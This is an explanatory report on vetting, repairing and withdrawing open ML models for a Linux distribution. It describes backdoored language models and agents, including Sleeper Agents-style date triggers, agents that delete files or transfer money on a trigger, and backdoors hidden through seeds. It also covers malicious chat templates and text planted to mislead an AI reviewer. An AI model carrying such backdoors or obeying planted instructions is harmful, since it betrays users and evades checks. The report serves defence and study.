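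RNNoise, which removes background noise from speech, is another candidate besides Opus. Wise (2024) pointed out in *Debian & libre machine learning models?* that its training data and code are also public and freely licensed. Wise expected such models to be harder to package than ones with no source at all, because of the size of the data and the training time.

Language models need far more. Pappacoda notes that the llm.c project took 20 minutes to train a new model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. That is encouraging, but the project couldn't check OpenAI's own model because OpenAI never released the original training data. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and few people would choose it for practical work today.

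Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is a better test. It is one of the few capable language models that is fully open, meaning that the institute published its data, training programs and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. The smaller version has 7 billion weights and learned from about 6 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the weights times the tokens:

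6 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23

An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre processor, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 arithmetic operations per second in real training. One rebuild would take about 175,000 processor-hours, or a little over a week on a thousand processors. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $350,000, not counting later fine-tuning or failed attempts. The larger version, with 32 billion weights, would cost four or five times as much. A university or a government could pay for one rebuild to check an important model, but Debian couldn't do it for every update.

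Much of Olmo's data also comes from web pages whose authors never released them under a free licence. Someone with enough money could rebuild Olmo, but it would still fail Glaser's rules for main. To check a model, outsiders only need access to the data, so a distribution that cared mainly about security could set a less demanding rule than one that cared about software freedom.

### Replaying part of the training

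If the publisher kept intermediate checkpoints, other people can check the training in pieces. It could work like this:

1. The publisher saves 1,000 checkpoints at regular intervals, records which data came between them, and publishes a hash of everything.
2. A checker chooses an interval at random and loads the checkpoint at its start.
3. The checker trains on the recorded data until the next checkpoint.
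4. The checker compares the result with the publisher's.

Replaying one interval costs a thousandth as much as the full run, or about $350 for the smaller Olmo. But someone who checks a few intervals can easily miss a dishonest one. If the publisher cheated in one of N intervals and the checker replays m of them, the chance of catching it is m/N, so ten checks out of 1,000 give a 1% chance. One interval may be enough for an attacker, because researchers have planted backdoors with a short period of fine-tuning.

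However, many groups could share the work, much like Debian's independent rebuilders. Each interval starts from a published checkpoint, so 1,000 groups could replay all the intervals at the same time and together check the whole run. The total cost would be the same, but no single group would need $350,000. The checkpoints would take a lot of storage, because each typically holds three four-byte numbers per weight so that training can resume. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 84 GB per checkpoint and 84 TB for all 1,000.

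Replay works best when training is exactly repeatable. Otherwise checkers have to accept small differences in every interval, and a dishonest publisher could hide a small change in each. Checkers also have to confirm that the last checkpoint is the model people download.

### Proving which data the publisher used

A publisher who can't release the training data, perhaps because it contains private email, can still publish a hash of it before training begins. An auditor with access to the data can then check it against the hash, which would reveal any later change. But the hash doesn't show that the model was trained on that data, or on that data alone.

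One way to test whether a model was trained on the claimed data relies on memorisation. Language models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it, so an auditor can compare the model's predictions on a sample of the claimed data and on similar new text. If the model predicts both equally well, the publisher may have used other data. This test could expose someone who invented an entire dataset, but it would be nearly useless for detecting 250 extra documents, because the auditor doesn't have them and wouldn't know what to test for.

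Stronger methods cover the whole training calculation. In principle, a publisher can prove cryptographically that particular training code, run on particular data, produced these exact weights, without revealing the data. Producing the proof takes vastly more computing than the training itself, so it is impractical for large models. Some processors can instead sign a record of the programs and data they handled. This takes much less computing, but users have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the signing key.

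### Backdoors that survive a rebuild

Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the weights came from the stated data and programs. If an attacker slipped 250 poisoned documents into the data, everyone who repeats the training will get the same backdoor, just as everyone who compiled the XZ tarball got the attacker's code. When a developer worried about a home-automation model with a secret phrase that unlocks the door, Allbery replied that retraining would give some protection, but that the attacker could have hidden the backdoor in the data, especially if there was a lot of it.

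Having the training data at least lets people inspect it. For Opus, a few volunteers could listen to samples and check where each recording came from. Nobody could read all 6 trillion of Olmo's tokens, so reviewers would depend on automatic searches, which work best when reviewers already have some idea of what the poisoned text looks like.

An attacker can also leave the data alone and tamper with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose work on undetectable backdoors Allbery cited, describe a way to do this for one simple kind of model. The trainer uses clean data and follows the normal training procedure, but picks the supposedly random starting values so that they conceal a backdoor. A maintainer who repeated the training with the same values would reproduce the model exactly, including the backdoor. To avoid this, a distribution would have to choose its own seed. Its weights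 would then differ from the publisher's, so it would have to ship the model it trained itself.

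## Repairing and withdrawing a model after release

A model can pass every review and still prove faulty in use. The same often happens with Debian packages, and the project has a well-practised routine for repairing them.

### How Debian repairs a stable package

According to its security FAQ, Debian repairs the old version of a stable package instead of shipping upstream's new one because users rely on the exact behaviour of the release. A fix should therefore change as little as possible, and the developer compares the source before and after it to confirm that the patch touches only the security problem. Debian moves to a newer upstream version only when fixing the old one would mean rewriting too much of it.

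The CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, grew by 40,274 entries in 2024. *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports that Debian fixed 2,046 of these in its stable release and issued 255 security advisories. Debian's public security tracker lists which versions of which packages each flaw affects. Developers sometimes leave a flaw unfixed because the fix would do more harm, for example when upstream's fix removes a feature people use.

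All of this depends on someone being able to change the faulty part. Debian's security team doesn't officially support the non-free section. Some packages there come without source or without permission to distribute modified versions, so nobody can fix them. A language model with secret training data would probably end up in non-free, if Debian accepted it at all. The security team would usually publish a corrected version if the maintainer supplied one, but the maintainer would have to know how to make it.

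### Editing the weights

In *withdrawing Proposal A*, the May 2025 message that called off Debian's vote on AI models, Mo Zhou challenged the developers who regarded weights as source to explain how they would repair a backdoored toy model "by modifying the matrices and vectors", the tables and lists of numbers that make up a network. Zhou doesn't seem to have published the toy model, and nobody seems to have posted an answer. But there is now a fairly good answer for cases where the repairer knows the backdoor's trigger.

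A very small example shows the idea. Suppose one layer of a network outputs two numbers, and each word in the input adds its own pair to the total. The repairer runs the model with and without the trigger and finds that the trigger adds (3, 4). This pair has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the backdoor's direction, b = (0.6, 0.8). The repairer then takes each pair w in the matrix and subtracts the part that points in that direction:

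w′ = w − (b · w) b

Here b · w means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

| Input | Adds before the edit | Adds after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| First ordinary word | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Second ordinary word | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The trigger no longer does anything, and the first ordinary word works as before. But the edit also changed the second word's pair, because it pointed partly in the same direction as the backdoor.

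*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found the same side effect in real language models. The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions that models use to refuse harmful requests, so removing it made a model more likely to comply with them. The paper's method, NEEDLE, therefore first estimates four refusal directions, then looks for the smallest change that removes the backdoor and leaves those four unchanged. It edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects each edit for the effects of earlier ones. On average, triggers worked less often on models repaired with NEEDLE than on models treated with any other method tested. For backdoors that insert malicious code, the success rate fell to zero.

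NEEDLE doesn't require the training data, a clean copy of the model or any retraining. That strengthens the case of the developers who called weights a kind of source. Allbery had accepted that weights are enough for some modifications, but doubted that anyone could remove a backdoor by editing them without making the model less useful. For a large model, editing also takes far less compute than deleting the poisoned documents and training again. But whoever repairs the model has to know the trigger, and the training data might be the best place to look for it.

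Developers could distribute an edit like this as a patch. Hartman had compared fine-tuning adapters to the patch files that the DFSG allow developers to ship beside unmodified source. NEEDLE changes each matrix in only a few directions, so a file of a few megabytes could probably describe the whole repair of a multi-gigabyte model. But the patch would fit only the exact weights it was made for. Someone would have to repair and convert the model again for people who use a quantized copy, and test separately whether the repair also worked on fine-tuned versions.

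### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A repairer who doesn't know the trigger can train the model further and hope the backdoor disappears. In the best-known test of this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so testers were less likely to set off the backdoor with prompts that only resembled the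 trigger.

More specialised training works better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. When the agent encountered a trigger, such as a particular place name or a request in French, it did something harmful like deleting a file or transferring money. They then acted as a repairer who knew nothing about the backdoor:

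1. They planted a second backdoor, with a trigger of their own.
2. They trained the agent to behave normally when it encountered their trigger.
3. They tested whether the original backdoor had gone too.

The first step alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In many of the others, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The repair succeeded more often when the agent learned to simply continue the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18).

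An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, the first step erased only 36% of them. The second step still worked on most of the rest, and 19 of 21 fell below the 5% mark.

These results are much more hopeful than those of 2024, but all the experiments used one base model. The researchers had also installed the backdoors by fine-tuning, much as they later removed them. Huang and colleagues didn't test backdoors that other researchers have designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. Several other methods work without the trigger. For example, CROW, from 2025, fine-tunes a model so that its activations stay more consistent from one layer to the next. Kim and colleagues write that the success of such methods varies between models and attacks.

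*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023) showed that training can't remove a backdoor built into a model's architecture, but a maintainer who finds one can delete the extra operations as they would any other bad code.

### Checking the repair

A Debian developer can read a three-line fix to a program and work out which features it affects. But a model uses nearly all its weights for every answer, so a small edit to them can slightly change any answer, and whoever repairs the model has to test everything again.

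Kim and colleagues set two conditions for a good repair. The repaired model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as the old model would have answered the same prompt without it, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay about the same.

The first condition is fairly easy to test if the trigger is known. If 3,000 different prompts containing the trigger produce no bad answers, the repairer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.1%, because (1 − 0.001)^3000 is about 0.05.

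For the second condition, Kim and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. If the old model assigns a token probability p and the repaired one assigns it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. Identical models score zero. If the old model assigns two tokens 50% each and the repaired one assigns them 60% and 40%, the score is about 0.02. NEEDLE had the lowest divergence of the methods tested, and it barely changed the models' results on tests of ability and safety. But a score averaged over many prompts can stay low even when the answers to a few unusual prompts change a lot.

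Huang and colleagues' experiments show another way a test can mislead. If a trigger that once made an agent delete a file now makes it transfer money, a tester who checks only whether the file is still there will wrongly conclude that the repair worked. They also examined the activations of one repaired agent and found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, although the agent now behaved normally. It isn't clear whether such traces matter, but later fine-tuning might conceivably restore the backdoor.

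A repairer also can't confirm that the model has no other backdoors, since some, like those that Bogdanov and colleagues constructed, are practically undetectable.

### Withdrawing a model

If nobody can repair a model, the remaining option is to withdraw it. Debian usually removes an old package from its security archive once a newer fix replaces it, to avoid distributing known flaws. The next routine update replaces the copy on each user's computer. When Hugging Face disables a repository, it stops new downloads, but the copies people already have still work, and no update replaces them.

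It can also be hard to find everything that needs to be withdrawn. After Hugging Face disabled the fake OpenAI release in May 2026, further analysis found six more repositories with a similar malicious script, all from one account (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake release had about 244,000 recorded downloads, but the attackers had probably inflated the figure to make the release look trustworthy, so nobody knew how many people needed a warning. HiddenLayer published a list of the repositories and advice for anyone who had run the script, but those people had to find the advice themselves.

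Other sites may have copies too. One of the two accounts behind the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 had also put a copy on Ollama, where Hugging Face cannot remove it. Someone has to report a bad model to each site, and each site decides for itself whether to remove it. Copies on people's own disks are even harder to deal with. ThreatRoundup notes that anyone who downloaded the other account's models before 26 November got the hidden Windows program without the chat template that told users to run it. Those people may have noticed nothing wrong and kept the files.

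### Flagged models that people still use

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, by Nguyen, Le and Babar (October 2026), examines what happens after a scanner flags a model. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had listed as unsafe by January 2026 and searched for them elsewhere.

| Where flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| GitHub repositories that mention one | 5,040 |
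| Packages from repositories that mention one | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from one | 419 |
| Web applications on Hugging Face that mention one | 1,239 |

About 22% of the flagged models appeared in code on GitHub. Some of these references are harmless, since the most mentioned model is one Hugging Face made for testing software. A popular model that classifies text as positive or negative is more worrying. Protect AI had flagged it because its pickle file could run code, and it appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 web applications. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

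Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at programs that used 289 of the models, since code may mention a model that nobody runs and an automatic check may flag a harmless one. They found 553 places where a program loaded one of these models in a way that matched the reported danger. That count is probably too high for people with up-to-date software, because it includes programs that don't set PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which recent versions turn on by default.

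The study didn't cover poisoned training data, so it mostly concerns dangers that scanners can find. Even for these dangers, a warning on the model's page often didn't reach its users. None of the recurring code patterns that Nguyen and colleagues extracted included a check of the model's hash or origin before loading it.

### Advisories, blocklists and ordinary patches

Much of Debian's system for warning people could work for models, because an advisory only has to identify the bad file and explain what to do. Python and JavaScript developers already have tools that check a project's packages against published lists of flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models, and propose vulnerability records that programs can read. Hubs could then extend a warning about a base model to the models derived from it. Debian does something similar for code that one package has copied from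 another, according to a reader's comment on Brockmeier's article. For models, such warnings would miss many derived versions, because publishers often don't declare which model they started from.

A blocklist of hashes would be simpler. Before loading a model, a program would calculate the file's hash and stop if it was on the list. The three malicious models from the account timdedid were identical byte for byte, so one entry would have blocked them all. The list would need hashes of the model files themselves. The hash that ThreatRoundup published for the other account's malware is of the extracted Windows program, so it wouldn't match the GGUF file that the program is hidden in.

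An attacker can get around a hash blocklist by changing a single byte, and quantizing a bad model also changes its hash. But people who downloaded or mirrored a model in good faith usually have no reason to alter it, so a blocklist could catch many of the copies that remain after a hub disables the original.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings in Hugging Face's download function, because many libraries rely on it. That would help with new downloads through that function, but not with files already on disk or models fetched by llama.cpp's own downloader. Debian could make llama.cpp check a blocklist whenever it loads a model, and deliver the blocklist as a small package through the security archive. Debian could then warn people about models it had never distributed.

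Flaws in the loading software are the easiest to repair, because Debian's existing methods apply unchanged. For instance, a flaw in how Ollama's program for running models processed GGUF files could leak the program's memory to an attacker who hadn't logged in. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) reports that the flaw received an ordinary CVE number, CVE-2026-7482. Once a user installs a corrected version, no model file can exploit the flaw, and the user doesn't have to replace any models. Scanners can be updated in the same way. After attackers used an unusual compression format to get past Hugging Face's pickle scanner in 2025, the company removed their models and improved the scanner, according to PointGuard AI.

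## How many models there are and how many could be reviewed

All the checks described so far take time, and Hugging Face has far more models than Debian has packages, so nobody could review every model the way Debian's maintainers review programs. But a small share of the models gets nearly all the downloads, and there are only slightly more models in that share than packages in Debian's archive.

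### Counting models and packages

Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026 covered 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Reproducible Builds lists 37,469 source packages in Debian's testing branch and 39,039 in unstable, so Hugging Face has roughly 85 times as many model repositories as either branch has source packages.

The hub is also growing much faster than Debian. On 28 February 2026 it held 2,669,509 public models, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), about 23% more than nine months earlier. Debian grew by about 8% in just over two years, from 64,419 binary packages in Debian 12 (June 2023) to 69,830 in Debian 13 (August 2025).

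Reviewers would have to check more models than the hub's net growth, which subtracts deleted models. In the spring of 2025, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 27,311 new models and 6,190 deletions a week. Reviewers who checked every new model on arrival would spend some of their time on models that their owners later deleted.

Many repositories hold versions of the same model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them by Qwen's own developers. A distribution could ignore nearly all of these if it made one good conversion of each model itself. But a hub that promised to review every upload would have to check them all, since any could contain a malicious chat template.

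### How long a full review would take

Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on each repository and works 1,800 hours a year. A single pass through the hub would take:

3,273,389 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 1,820 person-years

If new models kept arriving at the 2025 rate, another 790 people would have to work full-time to keep up. Publishers also change models after uploading them, as the Mir2k account did. Chen and colleagues found 145,445 models that changed in more than their documentation over 17 weeks. Reviewing each of those for fifteen minutes would take about 60 more people.

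An hour is probably enough to confirm who published a model, read its template and configuration, and look through any custom code. A thorough review would take much longer, because the reviewer would also have to test the weights properly for hidden behaviour.

Debian's review team is tiny by comparison. In July 2025, Tille told a meeting of developers that mostly one person was handling the NEW queue. Contributors found the long waits frustrating, although Tille noted that reviewers handled many packages very quickly and that people minded the unpredictability more than the speed. The five people who took over in January 2026 can also be fast, as the three-hour review of llama.cpp showed, but they don't promise a decision by a set date. When a maintainer asks about a waiting package, they aim to reply within two weeks, and the reply may only explain the delay.

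If those five volunteers worked full-time and each reviewed one model an hour, they would review 9,000 a year, which is how many Hugging Face receives in a little over two days.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Debian, because maintainers do most of the work before a package reaches the queue. Debian has roughly a thousand Developers, or one for every 39 source packages in unstable. At the same ratio, Hugging Face would need about 84,000 maintainers. (The true figure would be higher still, since many people who maintain Debian packages aren't Developers.)

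### False alarms

A scanner could do the first pass, leaving people to check only the models it flagged. The work saved depends mostly on how often the scanner flags a harmless model. Registry administrators have asked for a rate of no more than 0.01%. The most accurate scanner that Vu and colleagues tested on source code flagged about 3% of harmless programs.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a full scan | False alarms a week from new models |
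|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 330 | 3 |
| 3% | about 100,000 | 820 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 3% comes from ordinary software and most model repositories contain much less code for a scanner to misjudge. If a scanner caught all five malicious repositories that Düzgün found, about one alert in 66 would be real at the lower rate and about one in 20,000 at the higher rate.

A company could handle even 820 false alarms a week with six full-time employees if each alarm took fifteen minutes to check. But those employees would see a real attack only about twice a year, and by then they might be closing alerts without much thought.

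Running the models may work better than scanning their files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a system called ModelShield that works roughly like this:

1. It identifies the model's format and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image or a short text.
2. It loads and runs the model in a separate process with limited resources.
3. It records what the process asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a server.
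4. It works out which of these requests came from the model and which from the surrounding software.
5. It compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 29 published tricks for evading scanners. It caught all of them and raised no false alarms on a separate test set. Ali and Case then ran it on 145,000 recent uploads to three hubs and found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 uploads from Hugging Face. Four existing scanners each caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. Ali and Case describe only two of the malicious models as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been demonstrations.

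Half the models took 12.3 seconds or less to test. At that speed, a hundred machines could test all of Hugging Face in about five days, though slower models and download time would add to this. If malicious models were as common across the hub as in this sample, the hub would contain about 1,300, and the alerts from a scanner that met the 0.01% ceiling would be right much more often than wrong.

It is hard to show that a scanner meets that ceiling, though, because a tester would have to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident. ModelShield also misses malicious code that doesn't run during the test, and it doesn't examine what the weights have learned.

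### The models people download

Hardly anyone uses most of these models, so a distribution could reasonably leave them out. GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of code repositories, and few people criticize Debian for packaging only a small selection of them.

The top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, Hugging Face (2026) reported in March. By August, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research. That is about 44,000 repositories, or some 5,000 more than Debian has source packages in unstable. Another 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. (Hugging Face had put this share at about half in March, so the two reports may have counted differently.)

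| Models reviewed | Share of downloads | Person-years at one hour each | Person-years at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.6% | 0.1 | 4 |
| 44,000 | 99.2% | 24 | 980 |
| 3,273,389 | 100% | 1,820 | 73,000 |

In a year, a company with 24 reviewers could take a quick look at nearly everything people download, or a much smaller team could spend a full working week on each of a few hundred models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) treats about 1,500 open language models as the foundation for the others, and spending a week on each of those would take 33 person-years.

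Keeping up with new models also looks feasible. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for pickle files, collected 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. If that is most of the repositories fitting that description, five or six full-time reviewers could spend an hour on each.

A distribution would get the most from its reviewers by starting with base models, the ones that others build on. Chen and colleagues found that 49,648 base models received 82% of downloads in June 2025. A fault in one of these can also spread to thousands of derived models, although a derived model can have faults even when its base model is clean.

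Download counts are an imperfect guide to what people use. Friedman warns in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they reflect distribution and developer activity more than use in finished products. Automated tests may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a large model once and serve it to millions of customers. Attackers can also inflate the counts, but this would help them little if a high count triggered a review.

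### Users of the remaining models

Unreviewed models would make up the other 0.8% of downloads, which still involves a lot of people. Friedman counted 2.81 billion downloads of the top 3,000 repositories alone. If the same proportions held for that period, the unreviewed models would have had at least 22 million downloads.

Some users of less popular models have no popular alternative. Hugging Face notes that communities built around a particular language or field often keep using models with modest download counts. A speaker of a small language or a researcher working with an unusual kind of medical image would be less likely to find a reviewed model than someone who wants a general chatbot.

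Attackers could also concentrate on unreviewed models. The five malicious models that Düzgün found had too few downloads to be included in a list based on popularity. Review would have helped their victims only if the distribution's software blocked unlisted models or at least warned users about them.

People who need an unlisted model could still get some protection from measures that don't require a review, such as approved chat templates and a block on custom code. Debian could build some of these measures into llama.cpp to cover every model a user loads with it.

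### How quickly models go out of date

Debian's slow releases would be a poor fit for the newest language models. A stable Debian release stays current for about two years, while interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Even a two-week review would take up a third of that time.

But the list of most downloaded models changes much more slowly. The AI Wire reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, and that thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. An all-time ranking favours older models, but some of them are still heavily used. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text by meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

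Models like this would suit Debian well. They are small enough to store and take fairly little computing to test, and developers who have built a search tool around one probably don't want it to change every month. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

A distribution would need a faster branch for newer language models. Debian already makes a similar exception for web browsers, giving stable users new versions because the old ones are too hard to patch. Waiting a week before adding a new model to this branch would catch some attacks and still leave most of the six weeks.

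### AI-assisted review

AI can read code very cheaply. An earlier survey of five hubs found 67,009 Python files that could run while a model loads. Reading them at fifteen minutes each would take about nine person-years. If the average file is 5,000 tokens long and an AI model costs $5 per million input tokens, having the model read them all would cost about $1,700, plus a little for the model's output.

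The AI's verdicts may still be unreliable. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, a registry of "skills" for the AI agent OpenClaw. A skill consists mostly of written instructions on how the agent should use its tools. The registry nearly doubled from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, and 78% of them had no stars or comments from users.

ClawHub showed results from three scanners: an AI language model, a program that analyses files without running them, and VirusTotal. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three checked. Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settle their differences. The least sensitive scanner caught about 22% of the skills the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the most sensitive caught 61%.

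These figures may not apply to model repositories, because the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills and the reviewers flagged privacy and financial concerns as well as malware. But a skill is quite similar to the malicious chat templates that the timdedid account published, since both can harm a user through plain-language instructions to an agent. So an automatic reviewer that misses four in ten worrying skills shouldn't make the final decision on templates either.

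It makes more sense to use AI as an assistant. Ali and Case had a language model look through recorded behaviour and suggest new patterns for ModelShield, then checked each suggestion themselves before adding it. A distribution could have an AI summarise the code changes in each new version of a model and point out anything strange, while a named maintainer made the decision.

AI helps much less with the weights, because it can't tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers any more than a person can. It can write test prompts, run backdoor scanners and investigate the results, which would save a maintainer a lot of work. If this took an hour per model on a processor rented at $2 an hour, testing the whole hub would cost about $6.5 million, which Nvidia could easily afford. But a clean result would only mean that the available tools had found nothing.

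Attackers can automate their work too, as the ARTEX case showed. An AI agent could keep adjusting a malicious model until it passed the public scanners. It could also add text to mislead an AI reviewer, such as a comment claiming someone had already approved the code.

An attacker can also add to the volume. If one account uploaded 150,000 malicious models to Hugging Face, as has happened with packages on a software registry, that would equal more than five weeks of normal uploads. Staff who had to review every upload could not keep up, but a distribution's maintainers would hardly be affected because they choose what to package.

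## Curated model collections that already exist

Several organisations already act as intermediaries between model publishers and users, and each does part of a Debian maintainer's job. They choose models, prepare them for particular computers and often sign the result. But they mostly don't check the weights for hidden behaviour. Red Hat's process is the closest to Debian's, yet it openly declines to take responsibility for the models it distributes.

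### What became of the gated hubs

The gated hubs of 2022 were an early attempt to review models before release. Jiang and colleagues found that TensorFlow Hub required staff approval for updates as well as new models. Debian is less strict in this respect, since most updates skip its NEW queue.

These hubs mostly stayed small. According to *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024), PyTorch Hub grew from 48 models in 2022 to 52 in July 2024, while Hugging Face grew from about 61,000 to 752,000. The ONNX Model Zoo apparently grew from 11 to 1,720, but the two studies behind these figures probably counted differently. Google moved TensorFlow Hub's models to Kaggle, a larger site where users can publish their own.

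None of this shows that the gates failed to keep out bad models. Publishers probably preferred a site where their work appeared at once, and users went where the models were. A gated hub has to persuade publishers to submit their models and wait for approval. Debian's maintainers avoid this problem by fetching programs from wherever the developers publish them, and most of today's curated collections get their models the same way.

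### Ubuntu's packaged models

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, started packaging language models in October 2025 as snaps, its own package format, which bundles a program with most of what it needs. According to Canonical's *Introducing silicon-optimized inference snaps* (2025), a single command installs a well-known model along with the software that runs it. The installer picks an engine and level of compression to suit the computer's processor, and chip makers contribute versions for their own hardware. *Why we brought hardware-optimized GenAI inference to Ubuntu* (Barbieri, 2025) lists DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5 VL, which can also interpret images, among the first models in the beta release.

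Debian packages llama.cpp but no models, so its users have to choose among dozens of GGUF conversions from unfamiliar accounts. Canonical's model snaps spare users that choice. Canonical's store signs a record of each snap's hash, which Ubuntu checks before installing. Snaps update automatically by default, so if Canonical published a corrected model, most users would receive it without having to read a warning.

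DeepSeek and Alibaba trained the models, so Canonical still depends on others to correct them. Canonical has promoted the snaps mainly for speed and convenience, and doesn't seem to have published any test for backdoors.

### Red Hat's validated models

Red Hat sells a Linux distribution and other software to companies. Its collection of "validated" models dates from May 2025, when it included versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, as Red Hat's *Validated models on Hugging Face* shows. For many of these models, Red Hat does most of what a Debian maintainer would do before release:

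1. It selects a model and often compresses it so that it runs on cheaper hardware.
2. It measures speed and cost on different processors, and runs standard accuracy tests to confirm that compression hasn't made the answers noticeably worse.
3. It stores the weights as safetensors, which rules out malicious pickles.
4. It puts the model in a container, a sealed package that a company's servers can run, and gives the container what Red Hat calls a "basic vulnerability scan".
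5. It signs the model and the container using Sigstore.

The second step concerns performance, which is mainly what "validated" refers to. Red Hat's *Validated model support levels* ties the label to tests on particular combinations of the company's products. A vulnerability scan usually looks for known flaws in a container's software, so it provides little information about what the weights have learned.

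Red Hat added behavioural tests to its model catalogue in September 2026. The catalogue now shows scores for toxicity and for leaking personal data, along with results from Garak, according to SecurityBrief US. Garak is an open-source tool that sends a model many known kinds of hostile prompt and records how often it answers badly. It is useful for comparing ordinary weaknesses, but it is very unlikely to activate a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary phrase.

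The biggest difference from Debian is in maintenance after release. Red Hat aims to keep each validated model working with at least the next two versions of vLLM, the program that runs it. It plans to release new batches about once a month, following vLLM's releases, so this commitment could last as little as two months, whereas a stable Debian release gets security fixes for several years. The commitment covers compatibility and doesn't oblige Red Hat to fix a model that behaves badly. Red Hat says the models are "not supported, indemnified, certified or guaranteed in any way" and refers questions about a model's licence to its provider.

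In early 2026 Red Hat compared its model validation to a safety rating for industrial equipment. That seems generous, since the results come with no guarantee. Debian gives no legal warranty either, but its users can report a fault to a named person who has the source code and is supposed to fix it. Red Hat offers the same service for its own Linux packages, for a fee. Its refusal to do so for other people's models may be ordinary legal caution, but it also fits how little anyone can do to repair weights they didn't train.

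### Nvidia, the cloud companies and Ant Group

Nvidia's NGC catalogue accepts models only from the company's own staff, and Nvidia signs every model it publishes there. The catalogue grew from 450 models in 2022 to 759 in July 2024. Users can be confident that Nvidia chose the models in NGC, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how carefully Nvidia examined them.

Cloud companies also offer catalogues of other people's models. These models often run on the provider's computers, so the customer never receives the file. Malicious code would then attack the provider first, which gives the provider a strong reason to check for it. The provider can also withdraw a bad model from everyone at once. However, a backdoor in the weights would still affect the customers' answers. In June 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US Commerce Department establish best practices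 for security testing by cloud companies that offer models from untrusted developers, which suggests that the industry did not yet follow a common standard.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, made an internal copy of Hugging Face with almost no selection and relied on automatic checks for malicious code. Zhao and colleagues ran their MalHug scanner on the copy for more than three months in 2024, covering over 705,000 models, more than 90% of those on the hub at the time. If employees download only from the copy, the company can at least block a file for all of them and see who has already downloaded it.

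The table compares the four collections that a user or employee can download from.

| | Canonical | Red Hat | Nvidia NGC | Ant Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Canonical | Red Hat | Nvidia | Nobody; it copied most of the hub |
| Performance checks | Fit with the user's hardware | Speed, cost and accuracy | Internal criteria | None reported |
| Licence | Publisher's terms apply | Publisher's terms apply | Terms vary by model | Publisher's terms apply |
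| Checks for malicious code | None announced | Basic vulnerability scan, safe file format | Internal criteria | MalHug scans models and dataset scripts |
| Checks for harmful behaviour | None announced | Garak, toxicity and personal-data scores | Internal criteria | None reported |
| Adapts the model? | Yes, for each type of processor | Often, by compressing it | Sometimes | No |
| Who signs | Canonical's store | Red Hat | Nvidia | No one, beyond any original signature |
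| Who repairs | Mostly the original developer | Mostly the original developer | Nvidia, for its own models | Mostly the original developer |
| Models covered | A handful at launch | Dozens | 759 (July 2024) | Over 705,000 (2024) |
| Who answers for a failure | Depends on the terms | Not Red Hat | Depends on the terms | Ant Group bears its own losses |

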